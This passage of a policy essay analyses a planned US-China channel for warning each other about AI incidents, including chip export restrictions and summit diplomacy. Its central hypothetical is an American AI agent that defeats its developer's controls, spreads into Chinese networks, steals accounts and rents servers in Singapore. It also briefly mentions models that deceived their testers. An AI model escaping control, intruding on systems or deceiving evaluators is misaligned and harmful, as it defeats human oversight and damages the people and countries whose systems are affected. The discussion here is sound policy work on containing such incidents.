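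The Americans could leave out from the warning the training methods, the instructions given to the agent, its scores on hacking tests and how it defeated the developer's controls. Chinese engineers need none of this to remove the agent. The size of the weights file would help them search for large transfers, but it also indicates roughly how many numbers the model contains. A two-terabyte file that uses two bytes per number holds about a trillion of them. The Americans could instead say that the file is larger than 100 gigabytes and give its fingerprint, though the fingerprint would no longer match if the agent had split or altered the file.

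The choice would be harder if the agent was spreading through an unpatched software flaw. A full description would let Chinese companies protect themselves, but would also let Chinese hackers use the flaw against American companies. The message could instead name the affected product and advise operators to disconnect it until the manufacturer had a fix. Chinese investigators might still work out the flaw from the infected machines, so withholding the description would probably gain the Americans only a few days.

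Chinese officials could not verify that Washington had not sent the agent. But a government that was really attacking would be reluctant to hand over the addresses and stolen accounts its attack depended on. If blocking them stopped the intrusion, the American explanation would be more believable. This evidence is imperfect, since an attacker could hand over half of its addresses and keep the rest. It is also much weaker if China has already found the agent when the message arrives, because the message may then look like an excuse. Washington should therefore send the first message before it can fully explain what happened.

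The two countries' CERTs could exchange the addresses and fingerprints as they do for other intrusions. The new channel would also let one government tell the other who had lost control of the agent and whether anyone had ordered the intrusion, which a CERT has no authority to do. Singapore would need a warning too, because the agent rented servers there, but it is not party to the agreement.

The scenario optimistically assumes that the developer notices first. A Chinese victim might instead discover the intruder without knowing whose it was, as Hugging Face did. The most useful first message would then be a question from Beijing about whether the agent belonged to an American company. Bessent has described only warnings about a country's own models, but the term "communication channel" in the September texts is broad enough to include questions. The governments should agree on a deadline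 for answering questions too, and the United States would need a way to quickly ask every developer that might be responsible.

### Is the channel worth having?

Supporters can cite George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, who told Sedensky that the notification mechanism set a precedent other countries might follow. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a Chinese state media commentary, presents the dialogue as a regular platform for sharing experience and reducing misjudgements, and lists the handling of sudden dangers among the core topics. State media praise for an agreement Xi has just made is weak evidence of how China will behave, but it makes it easier for Chinese officials to work on the channel without seeming disloyal.

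In July, before the agreement, former American officials made a different argument, that AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may be the best way to win over sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say as little as possible. A channel limited to facts that help the recipient contain an incident would provide less intelligence but would probably last longer.

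Sceptics have good reasons to doubt the channel as it stands. The agreement is one sentence long, China has left American calls unanswered in several earlier crises, and neither government fully knows what happens inside its AI companies. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A channel could also do harm if officials trusted it too much. A government that expected a warning before anything serious happened might watch its own networks less carefully, or take silence as proof that an intrusion was deliberate.

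Still, most of these objections are weaker for emergency warnings, which can serve the sender's interests. A government whose AI agent has entered a rival's networks wants help stopping it and wants to avoid retaliation. The channel will probably never carry many reports of models that deceived their testers in a laboratory, but if someone answers the warnings, it would be worth having for escaped agents alone.

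### The November chip restrictions

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The rules also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. That day, a journalist asked China's foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. The ministry's Mao Ning objected to "closed, exclusive small circles" in AI, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026), but added that China and the United States were in contact about the leaders' meeting.

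The meeting went ahead. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described hand-holding and a brief hug, although disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. China had also continued with the New York talks in September, less than two weeks after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. Both episodes suggest that leaving chips and distillation out of the incident talks has worked so far.

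They are only a partial test, because China had other reasons to keep talking. It was hosting the summit and still had a tariff deal to finish with the United States. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the chip restrictions and the unfinished deal to strain relations further. Bessent added to the friction on 20 November by calling the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

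The leaders may settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce in Miami. They could also use the meeting to name the two offices that will run the channel, which would require no agreement on chips. The channel would face a harder test if the trade talks failed and an American official then sent Beijing a practice warning. It would pass, as the older hotlines did not, if a Chinese duty officer still acknowledged the warning within the hour.
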